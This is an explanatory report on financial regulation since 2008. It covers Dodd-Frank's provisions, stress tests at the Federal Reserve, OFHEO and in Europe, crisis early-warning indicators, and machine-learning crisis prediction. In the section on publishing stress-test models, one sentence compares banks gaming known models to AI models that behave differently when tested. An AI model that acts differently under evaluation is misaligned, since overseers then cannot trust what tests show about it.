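According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, the standards include annual stress tests and a limit of 25% of a firm's capital on its exposure to any one counterparty. The Act also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen AIG. Another provision, which lawyers named "Hotel California", stopped most large firms from changing their charter to escape Federal Reserve supervision.

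Securitisers must generally keep at least 5% of the risk in the loans they sell, and may not hedge it. Congress exempted pools containing only mortgages that meet a quality standard set by regulators.

In September 2008 the government let Lehman go bankrupt and lent public money to AIG. Dodd-Frank restricted such loans. The Federal Reserve can still lend to nonbanks in an emergency, but only through a broadly available programme that the Treasury secretary approves, so it could not repeat the AIG loan in the same form.

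Large firms must write resolution plans, known as living wills, to make bankruptcy more workable. The Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills* describes these as "credible" plans showing how bankruptcy law could resolve the firm quickly and in an orderly way. Each firm has to work out which of its companies hold which contracts, and which services must continue if the parent fails. Officials had no comparable plan when they tried to understand Lehman's derivatives in August 2008.

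If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, find a plan deficient, they can tighten the firm's requirements and eventually order it to sell businesses. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. That December they barred Wells Fargo from buying nonbank companies or setting up new international banking units until it fixed its plan.

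Dodd-Frank created the Orderly Liquidation Authority for firms whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The Federal Reserve and usually the FDIC recommend its use, the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president, and the FDIC takes control of the firm. The FDIC must wind the firm up and may not use taxpayers' money to rescue it.

The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to wind up a failing firm in an orderly way, within limits based on the firm's assets. If selling those assets does not repay the loan, the FDIC charges the rest of the financial industry. Banks pay nothing in advance, but the survivors could be charged when they are weak themselves. Opponents objected that officials could favour some creditors over others. Regulators did not use the power in its first 15 years, so nobody has seen whether it can close a global bank without causing a panic.

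### Clearing houses and missing data

To prevent a repeat of AIG, Dodd-Frank requires firms to put many standardised derivatives through a clearing house, which becomes the counterparty to both the buyer and the seller. The clearing house takes collateral from both sides at the start and settles their gains and losses at least daily. If a member fails, the clearing house uses that member's collateral first and then a fund that all members pay into.

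Under this system, AIG would have had to put up collateral from its first contract, and the clearing house would have known how much protection AIG had sold. But AIG's contracts covered custom-made securities that a clearing house would have struggled to price, so the clearing rule would probably not have applied to many of them. Dodd-Frank requires firms to report contracts that don't go through a clearing house, and regulators later required large dealers to exchange collateral on them.

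Kress and Zhang count central clearing and the limit on exposure to one counterparty as the two truly macroprudential reforms, because both act on the links between firms. But central clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing houses. The failure of one could hurt nearly every large dealer at once, so Dodd-Frank put the most important clearing houses under stricter supervision and gave them access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve.

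Dodd-Frank also created the Office of Financial Research, a unit of the Treasury that gathers data and studies risks across the financial system. It can require financial companies to supply data. If they refuse, it can issue a subpoena, provided its director finds in writing that the office needs the information. The office also helped develop a global system of identification codes for companies, which lets a supervisor add up everything that one borrower owes to firms.

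The Office of Financial Research's slow progress on bilateral repo, the market that economists had struggled to trace, shows that legal powers alone don't produce data. In 2024, 14 years after Congress created it, the office adopted a rule requiring large participants to report those trades daily.

### Councils that watch the whole system

To cover the gaps between existing supervisors, several governments set up councils, with very different powers.

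| Body | Who sits on it | What it can order | What it can recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US, 2010) | Treasury secretary as chair, eight agency heads and an insurance expert, all with votes; five non-voting advisers | Federal Reserve supervision of a designated nonbank; data collection by the Office of Financial Research | Stricter standards for firms or activities |
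| European Systemic Risk Board (EU, 2010) | Mainly central bank governors, with EU supervisors, the European Commission and outside experts | Nothing | Action by the EU, governments or supervisors, which must act or explain why not |
| Financial Policy Committee (UK, 2013) | Bank of England officials, the head of the conduct regulator and outside experts; one non-voting Treasury official | Certain capital, leverage and mortgage-lending limits, through the regulators | Anything else that would reduce systemic risk |
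| Financial Stability Board (G20, 2009) | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies | Nothing | International standards, backed by peer review |

The Bank of England's committee has the strongest powers. It sets the British countercyclical buffer itself, and regulators must carry out its directions. In 2014 it recommended that lenders limit loans of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income to 15% of their new mortgages, and regulators complied. The following year, Parliament gave it the power to order limits of this kind.

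The European board has to rely on publicity and persuasion. In November 2016 it warned eight countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, about risks in their housing markets, but it could not make any of them restrict lending. The Financial Stability Board has even less legal authority. It works by consensus among governments, and its standards are not binding until countries adopt them.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council consists largely of the heads of existing agencies. It can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, but it cannot write capital rules or limit mortgage lending. When it recommends a stricter standard, the responsible agency must adopt one the council accepts or explain within 90 days why it has not.

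Even a proposed recommendation can have some effect. In August 2012 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission lacked the votes from her fellow commissioners to propose new rules for money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The Financial Stability Oversight Council published its own proposals that November, and the commission adopted reforms in 2014. The council's proposals made it harder for the commission to do nothing, though it might have acted anyway.

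The council must also report to Congress every year. The amended *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (govinfo, 2025) requires each voting member to sign a statement that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to keep the system stable, or else say what more they should do. Officials who see a danger must therefore disclose it or sign something untrue, though they can still sign in good faith if they have missed it.

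## Do stress tests find hidden weaknesses?

Officials can only warn about dangers they have noticed, and stress tests are one of their main ways of looking for dangers that nobody has reported. A stress test estimates how much a firm would lose in a severe hypothetical scenario and how much capital it would have left. American supervisors have used these tests to calm a panic and to set capital requirements. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed one of these tests a few months before both collapsed.

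### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The American test starts with a scenario that sets paths for 28 economic and financial variables over just over two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) built the 2026 test around a severe global recession in which US unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Eight banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock, and ten banks must assume that their largest counterparty defaults.

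Banks supply data on their loans and securities, and the Federal Reserve runs the data and the scenario through its own models. Some models estimate how many borrowers would default as unemployment rises and property prices fall. Others estimate each bank's income, expenses and changes in the value of its securities. The Federal Reserve combines these estimates to project the bank's capital in each quarter of the scenario.

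Suppose the bank with $100 of mortgages and $100 of company loans has $18 of common equity, or 12% of its $150 of risk-weighted assets. In the scenario, it loses $10 on its loans but earns $5.50 after expenses, so its common equity falls by $4.50 to $13.50. That is 9% of risk-weighted assets, still twice the 4.5% minimum.

Since 2020 the size of this fall has also set part of each large bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines the stress capital buffer, which also has a floor of 2.5%:

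Stress capital buffer = largest projected fall in the common equity ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The example bank's ratio fell by 3 percentage points. If the bank plans to pay $0.75 in dividends over the year, which is 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8%, or $12 of common equity, before any G-SIB surcharge. For large American banks, this buffer replaces the fixed conservation buffer, so a bank that would lose more in a recession has to hold more capital beforehand.

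### The test that calmed a panic

In February 2009 Treasury secretary Timothy Geithner announced a test of the 19 largest American banking companies. Investors knew that banks faced heavy losses but not how large each bank's would be, so they distrusted nearly all of them. In the supervisors' harsher scenario, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. In May the supervisors published their results, estimating that the 19 companies would lose about $600 billion over two years in that scenario. Ten of them needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and Bank of America needed nearly half of that.

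Supervisors normally keep their opinions of individual banks secret. This time they published estimated losses for each company by type of loan, so analysts could compare the figures with their own. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later found that investors had largely worked out which companies would be short of capital, but learned from the results how large the gaps were. Investors can tolerate a gap of a few billion dollars more easily when they know its size.

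The results were also believable because the Treasury had promised capital to any of the companies that could not raise it from investors. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) calls this promise critical to the test's perceived credibility. Without it, announcing that Bank of America was $34 billion short might have started a run on the bank, and supervisors would have had a strong reason to keep their estimates low. Only GMAC, which mainly made car loans, had to get its missing capital from the Treasury.

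The test probably accounts for only part of the recovery. Bank shares had started to rise in March, two months before the results, and the government was running several other rescue programmes.

### Passing in July, failing by autumn

European supervisors also published their results, but they had no common fund to cover any capital shortfalls. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later Ireland agreed to an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a harsher test, using outside consultants to estimate loan losses. It found that those two banks and two smaller lenders needed €24 billion.

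Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent to local governments, did even better in the next European test, in July 2011. Its projected capital ratio was 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. By October the Belgian and French governments were breaking it up. Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing. When lenders grew nervous about its holdings of Greek and other southern European government bonds, they stopped renewing their loans. Its derivatives contracts also required it to hand over more and more collateral.

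The test had measured Dexia's capital, but Dexia ran out of cash. Supervisors had also assumed that no European government would default on bonds that banks meant to hold until repayment, although the risk was public knowledge and investors were worrying about it. Assuming a default in an official scenario would have been politically awkward, and if the test had then found large capital shortfalls, someone would have had to say which government would cover them.

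### A state-of-the-art test that went stale

The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not have that problem with house prices, but it still failed. In 1992 Congress created a supervisor for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base their capital requirements partly on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to produce the test, which experts called state of the art when it took effect in 2002. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

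Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported enough capital to pass their regulator's stress test in all 24 quarters up to mid-2008. The government took control of them that September, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Meanwhile, borrowers' behaviour changed. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted, even when the economists gave it the actual path of house prices. Re-estimating the model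 every quarter on recent loans would have cut its errors after 2006 by about half.

The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for the first ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak, while actual prices fell almost 18%. Frame and colleagues criticise the early rise, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. They don't blame OFHEO for failing to imagine an unprecedented national fall, since few others did, and a test harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth. With an updated model, some extra variables and the actual fall in prices, the test would have shown too little capital by the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover.

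The companies would have passed even this improved test in 2005, because it counted only the loans they already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave out future lending because any assumption about it would be speculative. That was true, but leaving it out meant assuming that two fast-growing companies would make no more loans.

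Acting on a warning in late 2006 would also have been painful, because the companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly or buy fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues note that the resulting squeeze on credit might have made the crisis worse. A stress test is most useful to supervisors when it finds trouble during a boom, but a test based on recent experience is least likely to find trouble then.

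### Why $708 billion of losses barely dented capital

The Federal Reserve has tested large banks regularly since the crisis. Their common equity ratios have more than doubled since 2009, although the new capital rules also contributed. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve reported that all 32 banks tested that year would stay above their minimum requirements in the test's hypothetical scenario. Together they would lose more than $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. Their combined common equity ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to 11.2%.

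The fall was small because the banks were also projected to earn more interest. According to the Federal Reserve, this more than made up for loan losses, which were higher than in 2025. Banks had just had a good year, which raised the models' projections of income under stress. Interest rates also fell less in the new scenario, with the yield on ten-year government bonds dropping to 2.3%, compared with 1.0% in the 2025 scenario. Economic output fell less too, by 4.6% rather than 7.8%, though commercial property and share prices fell further.

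The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) objects that the test counts the income high rates bring to banks but not all of the losses they cause. When rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose value, and a bank can leave much of that loss out of its capital until it sells them. Such losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In the Federal Reserve's scenario, interest rates always fall as unemployment rises, so the test never covers a recession in which inflation keeps rates high.

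The objection is strong, but the test does take some account of bond prices. For some large banks, it counts gains and losses on available-for-sale securities, and smaller gains on those securities lowered projected capital in 2026. A bank can still pass without anyone asking what would happen if it had to sell its other bonds while rates were high.

The 2.5% floor also starts to matter more than the test when projected falls are this small. A bank whose ratio falls by 1.6 points has a buffer above the floor only if its planned dividends exceed 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets. The 2026 results will not change any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve froze the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

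### Publishing the test in advance

For years the Federal Reserve published its scenario before each test but described its models only in outline. Banks complained that they could not check calculations that might require them to hold billions of dollars more capital. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised reforms, citing changes in administrative law. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the scenarios before they take effect, as it can on other rules.

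The Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The board will now invite comments on its scenarios every year, and on important changes to its models before it makes them. From 2028 it will set each bank's buffer from the average of the bank's last two results. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks instead of one, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count. According to 鲍's report for a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the board expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

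Averaging stress test results makes planning easier for banks but slows the response to new dangers. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 5%, its buffer will rise only to 4% in the first year. The Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging would make requirements slightly stricter while results are improving and hold them down when results start to worsen, which is when banks most need to build up capital.

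The argument for openness is about both fairness and accuracy. American agencies normally have to publish binding rules and consider objections before enforcing them. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), a memo by the Federal Reserve Board's staff, predicts that academics, analysts and banks will find ways to improve the models once they can see the equations. Investors could also judge each bank's risks better.

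The same memo concedes that publication could create a "model monoculture", in which banks all rely on the official models and make the same mistakes. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally risky, but the official model underestimates losses on one of them. A bank that knows the equations can make more of those loans without raising its buffer as much as it should. If every bank does the same, the whole system becomes exposed to the model's error. The Democratic legislators Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters complained on the Senate Banking Committee's website that banks would help choose the questions and then get the "answer key". AI developers have a related problem with models that behave differently when tested.

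The board can limit this in a few ways. Under the 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, it would test balance sheets as they stood on 30 September and publish the draft scenario around 15 October, too late for banks to rearrange their holdings for that year's scenario. Banks would still know the models, however, and Lehman's Repo 105 deals showed how much a bank can change its balance sheet for the end of a quarter. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said examiners would watch for changes in banks' portfolios and make sure banks had enough capital. That would rely heavily on examiners' judgement, which the published models are partly meant to replace.

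### What the Fannie Mae record says about openness

The law required OFHEO to publish its whole model, down to the estimated coefficients, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had six years to adapt to a known test. There is little sign that they did. They bought some loans made without full proof of the borrower's income, and the model ignored loan documentation. But when Frame and colleagues added documentation and credit scores to the model, its forecasts barely improved. Adding local unemployment and more local house prices improved them much more.

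The two companies also had little reason to game the test, because a separate statutory minimum required more capital than the test did. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% from 2003 to 2007, while its statutory minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. Large banks today have much more to gain from gaming their stress test, because it can directly raise the capital they must hold. The Fannie Mae record therefore cannot show that large banks won't game a published model.

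It better supports a different worry, that public comment makes a test slow to change. Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO may have left its model alone partly because any material change would have required a cumbersome public process. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the September reforms, had similarly argued in February that public comment would cause the tests to stagnate and that this was already happening (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). The board had kept its models largely unchanged for 2026 and frozen the buffers because the models were out for comment. A freeze of a year or so is much less serious than OFHEO's, but it happened the first time the board tried the new process.

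Publishing OFHEO's model also didn't lead to the correction that supporters of publication would expect. Anyone could have re-estimated the model on newer loans, although good data were harder to get then. The model stayed the same until the companies failed, whatever outsiders said about it.

How far the Federal Reserve repeats this mistake depends on which changes need public comment. The 2025 proposal would require comment on model changes that move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. It defined a model change as a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one, so the board could apparently re-estimate an old model on new data without public comment. Doing that would have fixed a good part of OFHEO's error. Adding a new variable that mattered, such as local house prices, would probably have to wait for comments. New kinds of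 risk often need new variables, so the rule would delay the changes that are most valuable to make quickly.

American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr would rather make the tests non-binding and raise minimum capital requirements instead. Supervisors could then change the models whenever they learned something, and banks would have a weaker claim to comment in advance because the tests wouldn't set their capital. But a bad result would no longer raise a bank's requirement automatically. A supervisor would have to decide to act on it, probably while the bank was still profitable and its managers disagreed.

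## Can financial crises be seen coming?

A supervisor who wants banks to hold more capital during a boom has a better case with evidence that a crisis is likely. Timothy Geithner, who announced the 2009 stress test, later wrote that "financial crises cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted", and Henry Paulson and Ben Bernanke have taken much the same view. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) quote all three men in *Predictable Financial Crises* and disagree with them. Many countries show the same warning signs for several years before a crisis, and economists have measured how reliable those signs are, although nobody has found a way to predict the date of a crisis.

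### Building an alarm and scoring it

An early-warning indicator is a number that tends to rise before crises, combined with a threshold. It raises an alarm when the number passes the threshold. To score the indicator, researchers run it over decades of data from many countries and compare its alarms with a list of past crises. They usually count an alarm as right if a crisis began within the next three years. The indicator can miss a crisis or give a false alarm.

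The best-known indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. If a country's households and businesses owe 160% of a year's GDP, and the long-run trend for that ratio has reached 154%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Debt usually grows faster than the economy as a country's financial system develops, so subtracting the trend leaves only the excess.

Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, tested the gap and other candidates on data from 36 countries, some of it going back to 1960. For the gap, they had enough data to cover 36 crises. Their results show how the choice of threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

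| Alarm is on when the gap exceeds | Crises caught | False alarms, as a share of non-crisis periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% |

Which row is best depends on the official's priorities. One who fears missing a crisis will choose a low threshold, while one who fears restricting useful lending will choose a high one. Drehmann and colleagues required an indicator to catch at least two-thirds of crises, then looked for the lowest ratio of the false alarm rate to the share of crises caught. An indicator with no information would score 100%. The gap's best ratio was 11 divided by 67, or 16%, compared with 60% for GDP growth and 79% for bank profits.

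Market prices were also poor predictors of crises. The cost of insuring banks' debt against default stayed low and steady until a crisis was close, although the data covered only four crises. Investors were similarly calm before 2008.

Researchers can also compare indicators without choosing a threshold. For each indicator, they plot the share of crises caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the chance that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen period before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one that does no better than a coin toss.

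*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) used the AUC to compare six indicators in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The credit-to-GDP gap was the best single indicator from five years to two years before a crisis. The share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments was the best indicator closer to the crisis. The earlier signal is more useful for setting capital requirements, because banks need time to build up capital.

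### When credit and prices rise together

Claudio Borio, who gave one of the warnings at Jackson Hole in 2003, had published an indicator with Philip Lowe the year before. They found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. In 2012 Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested credit growth in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that it predicted crises only weakly. When lending grew one standard deviation faster than usual in a year, the chance of a crisis over the next five years rose by 2.8 percentage points.

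Greenwood and colleagues got almost the same result from their own data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, which included 50 crises. They then found a much stronger signal when credit and asset prices both grew fast. They put a country in a "red zone" if its debt relative to GDP had grown faster over three years than in 80% of the sample and its asset prices had grown faster than in two-thirds of it. They defined one red zone for business debt and share prices, and another for household debt and house prices.

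A country in the business red zone had a 45% chance of a crisis within three years. In the household red zone the chance was 37%, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor prices were growing unusually fast. Countries were in both zones in only 19 country-years, including Japan in 1988, and a crisis followed within three years in 15 of them. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006.

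A rule fitted to past crises may seem more accurate than it is because of hindsight. Greenwood and colleagues checked for this by setting each year's thresholds from earlier data only, and separately by ending the analysis before 2008. Both checks gave similar results. The small number of crises is a harder problem to solve. The business red zone covered 75 country-years, and 34 of them were followed by a crisis, but there were only 20 separate crises because a boom usually lasts several years. Many countries also boomed together in the mid-2000s and crashed together in 2007 and 2008. The statistical tests allow for this overlap, but the true share of red-zone years followed by a crisis could still be a good deal higher or lower than 45%.

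The red zones also missed 18 of the 50 crises. Looser thresholds would have caught nine of these, but only 20% of the alarms would have been right. Seven of the remaining nine crises came soon after an earlier crisis, before there had been time for another boom.

### Why most alarms can be false

An indicator can catch most crises and still be wrong most of the time, because crises are rare. Suppose crises strike in 4% of years, and an indicator catches 70% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. In 1,000 years of data there will be 40 crisis years, and the indicator will catch 28 of them. It will also give false alarms in 20% of the 960 quiet years, which is 192. Only 28 of the 220 alarms, or about 13%, are right. In general:

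Share of alarms that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (how often crises happen), c is the share of crises caught, and f is the false-alarm rate. The answer is very sensitive to b. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) reports that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, about 8% of the same indicator's alarms would be right.

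The red zones do better than 13% partly because they predict a crisis within three years, not in a particular year. If each year carries a separate 4% risk, about 11.5% of years are followed by a crisis within three years. The same indicator, scored over three years instead of one, would be right 31% of the time. The red zones are also strict, so their alarms are rare. Even so, a country in the business red zone had only a 13% chance of a crisis in the following year.

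An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on if crises cost far more than precautions. Greenwood and colleagues assume that a crisis costs 150% of a year's GDP, because output usually never returns to its old path. If strong early action made a crisis 30% less severe, but cost 1% of GDP for two years when no crisis was coming, acting would save 45% of a year's GDP when the alarm was right and cost 2% when it was wrong. On these numbers, the best threshold for raising an alarm catches 68% of crises, although only 31% of its alarms are right. Ignoring nearly all alarms would make sense only if early action reduced a crisis's severity by about 2% or less.

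The 30% is an assumption, and Greenwood and colleagues say they lack rigorous estimates of what early action achieves. They also found that GDP grew fairly normally after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little harm. But this mostly shows that some booms end harmlessly. The harm from a false alarm comes from the precautions taken in response, and most of the governments in the sample had probably not taken any. The case for acting on uncertain warnings is still strong, because the estimated benefit could be several times too high and acting would still be worthwhile.

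### The countries that 2008 hit hardest

If booms cause crises, the countries with the biggest booms should have suffered most in 2008. Rose and Spiegel tested this on 107 countries in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009). They measured how badly each country fared by combining changes in its GDP, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating. They then tried to explain the differences with more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including credit growth, house prices and the quality of bank regulation.

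Of the possible causes, only the rise in share prices before the crisis reliably predicted its severity. House prices and regulation did not. Rose and Spiegel point out that they had set themselves an easy task, because they already knew that a crisis had happened and when. A real warning system would have to predict the timing too. Their 2011 update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, again found few clear and reliable indicators, though countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected from the slowdown.

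This finding need not contradict the red-zone results, because the studies address different questions. Greenwood and colleagues estimate when a country is in danger, while Rose and Spiegel examine which countries suffer most from a single worldwide shock. Rose and Spiegel also leave out the links between countries, which they say might explain their result. These links can matter a lot. In 2007 Germany was nowhere near a red zone, yet it had a crisis in 2008, and losses on foreign assets were an important reason. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of all countries in the red zones to their forecast, Germany's estimated risk of a crisis within three years rose to 37%.

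Domestic lending figures can give some warning to a country with a lending boom, but much less to a country whose banks have bought securities from that boom. A German supervisor looking only at German borrowers in 2006 would have had little reason to worry.

### Turning the gap into a capital requirement

The Basel Committee built the credit-to-GDP gap into its rules through the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks must build up during credit booms and may use when losses arrive. Its guide to setting the buffer is a simple formula. The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when it is above 10. Between those points it rises in a straight line:

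Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. The bank in the earlier examples, with $150 of risk-weighted assets, would need nearly $1.90 of extra common equity.

The formula depends on the trend, which is hard to measure. The Committee's method draws the line that minimises the following sum:

Sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The first part keeps the line close to the data, and the second penalises changes in its slope. The Committee prefers a λ of 400,000, compared with the usual 1,600 for business cycles. This value makes the trend very smooth and is based on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles.

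A supervisor setting the buffer today has to estimate the current trend from past data alone, which is less reliable than estimating a trend with data from both before and after. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the American gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, mostly because data from later years changed the estimate of the earlier trend. Corrections to the lending and GDP figures accounted for very little.

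American officials following any of several versions of the gap would have raised the buffer between 2001 and 2003, although later data showed no excess credit. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a 2-point buffer in late 2001 could have left banks $58.8 billion short of capital if they wanted to keep a 1-point cushion above the requirement. They cite a finding that banks cut lending by $1.86 for every dollar of capital they lack, which would mean about $110 billion less lending just after a recession.

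This is a serious problem for anyone using the gap to measure how much credit is too much, but a smaller one for anyone using it to warn of crises. Drehmann and colleagues calculated the trend for each quarter using only data up to that quarter, so their table already shows how the gap performs without later data. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that the gap should be judged by how well it signals crises, because it is meant to guide the build-up of bank capital, not to set a target for lending.

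The false alarms of 2001 to 2003 may also have been early rather than wrong. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002, five years before its crisis, so the red-zone alarms of 2002 and 2003 count as false under the three-year rule. But a bank that had started building capital in 2003, and kept it, would have been in a better position in 2007.

The gap is little help in deciding when to let banks use the buffer. Once a crisis starts, GDP falls and companies draw on existing credit lines, so the ratio of debt to GDP can stay high for a year or two. Drehmann and colleagues found no economic or banking indicator that marked the start of even two-thirds of crises. Market prices react faster but give many false signals. Officials have to decide for themselves when to release the buffer, and the Committee's framework lets them depart from the formula at any stage.

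They have used this freedom. Norway and Sweden first required the buffer in 2015, and Hong Kong and Britain followed over the next three years. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero and Britain from 1% to zero, to encourage banks to keep lending. Britain later raised its rate again, and it reached 2% in July 2023. The formula would have given no buffer then, because Britain's credit gap was far below zero, as the trend still reflected the borrowing boom before 2008. The Bank of England had decided that banks should hold some capital it could release even in ordinary times, since not every shock follows a credit boom.

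The Federal Reserve set out in 2016 how it would use the countercyclical buffer, but had not raised the rate above zero by 2025. The formula would usually have produced a zero rate too, because the American credit gap was negative for most of that period. But the zero rate meant that American officials had no countercyclical buffer to release in March 2020.

### Would machine learning do better?

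The red zones use two numbers for each sector of a country's economy. Regulators now collect far more data, including the individual holdings of many investment funds. Machine-learning models can search these data for patterns that no economist has thought to look for.

*AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) describes a model of this kind, built by Antonio Coppola of Stanford and Christopher Clayton of Yale. They trained a neural network on 14 years of data about which investors held which assets. The data ended in 2019, but the model accurately predicted how investors would trade in the market crash of early 2020. A regulator could use it to see who is likely to sell in a panic, and therefore which assets are most exposed to a spiral of forced sales.

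The model predicted what investors would do once the crash had begun. Despite the article's title, it did not predict the crash itself, which came from a pandemic. Knowing who would sell is still valuable, and supervisors lacked that knowledge before 2008.

Coppola also warns that once investors knew regulators relied on the model, some might buy the assets it marks as fragile, expecting the government to step in if prices fell. Others might move their risks to "a corner of the financial system that remains more invisible to the regulator". Regulators also cannot use a model that has learned only from past behaviour to work out whether a new rule would help, because the rule would change that behaviour. Coppola and Clayton therefore suggest using the model to find weak points and economic theory to choose the remedy.

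A more basic objection, from a 2023 paper by Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, is that the data needed to predict a crisis arrive too late. They accept that all crises share the same underlying weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets. But the details differ each time, almost by definition, because supervisors would have acted if they had recognised the pattern. It became clear only after 2008 that the records to study were those of subprime loans inside structured securities. Before then, those loans were one of countless possible sources of trouble, and monitoring every source would have produced mostly false alarms.

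*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) adds that some of the data that mattered in 2008 did not exist, and that the law prevented officials from combining much of the data that did exist. It concludes that AI will be least reliable when the decisions matter most.

Their objection is convincing for methods that learn from past crises. The red-zone study had only 50 crises to work with, and using a more powerful model doesn't add any. (AI has had no comparable crises, so there would be no data to calibrate a similar gauge for AI.) Successful prevention also makes the record less reliable. Danielsson (2025) observes in *AI and financial stability* that we don't know about the crises that somebody prevented. If officials act on an alarm and the crisis never comes, researchers will probably record the alarm as false.

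The objection is weaker against systems that can work out how a product might fail without having seen it fail. Anyone who read enough of AIG's swap contracts could have seen, without data from an earlier crisis, that the company might run out of cash. AI systems can now read that many contracts, though someone would still have to collect them.

The objection doesn't much weaken the case for the simple indicators either. American household debt and house prices were public, and they put the country in the red zone for five years before the crisis. Nobody could have predicted from them that the losses would come through AIG or Lehman, but supervisors did not need to know that to ask every bank to hold more capital.

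## How does a government decide which firms are systemically important?

To cover firms like AIG and Lehman Brothers, Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate nonbanks one at a time as threats to the financial system, which puts them under Federal Reserve supervision. Congress could have set a size threshold for stricter supervision, as it did for banks, but a size that is dangerous in a lender may be harmless in a fund manager. The council has designated four firms, and none of them still has the label.

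### The legal test

Only financial companies are eligible. At least 85% of a firm's revenue or assets must come from financial activities, so an AI developer would not qualify no matter how many banks relied on it. The council can designate an eligible firm if "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten US financial stability. It can also designate a healthy firm whose size, connections or mix of activities could pose the same threat.

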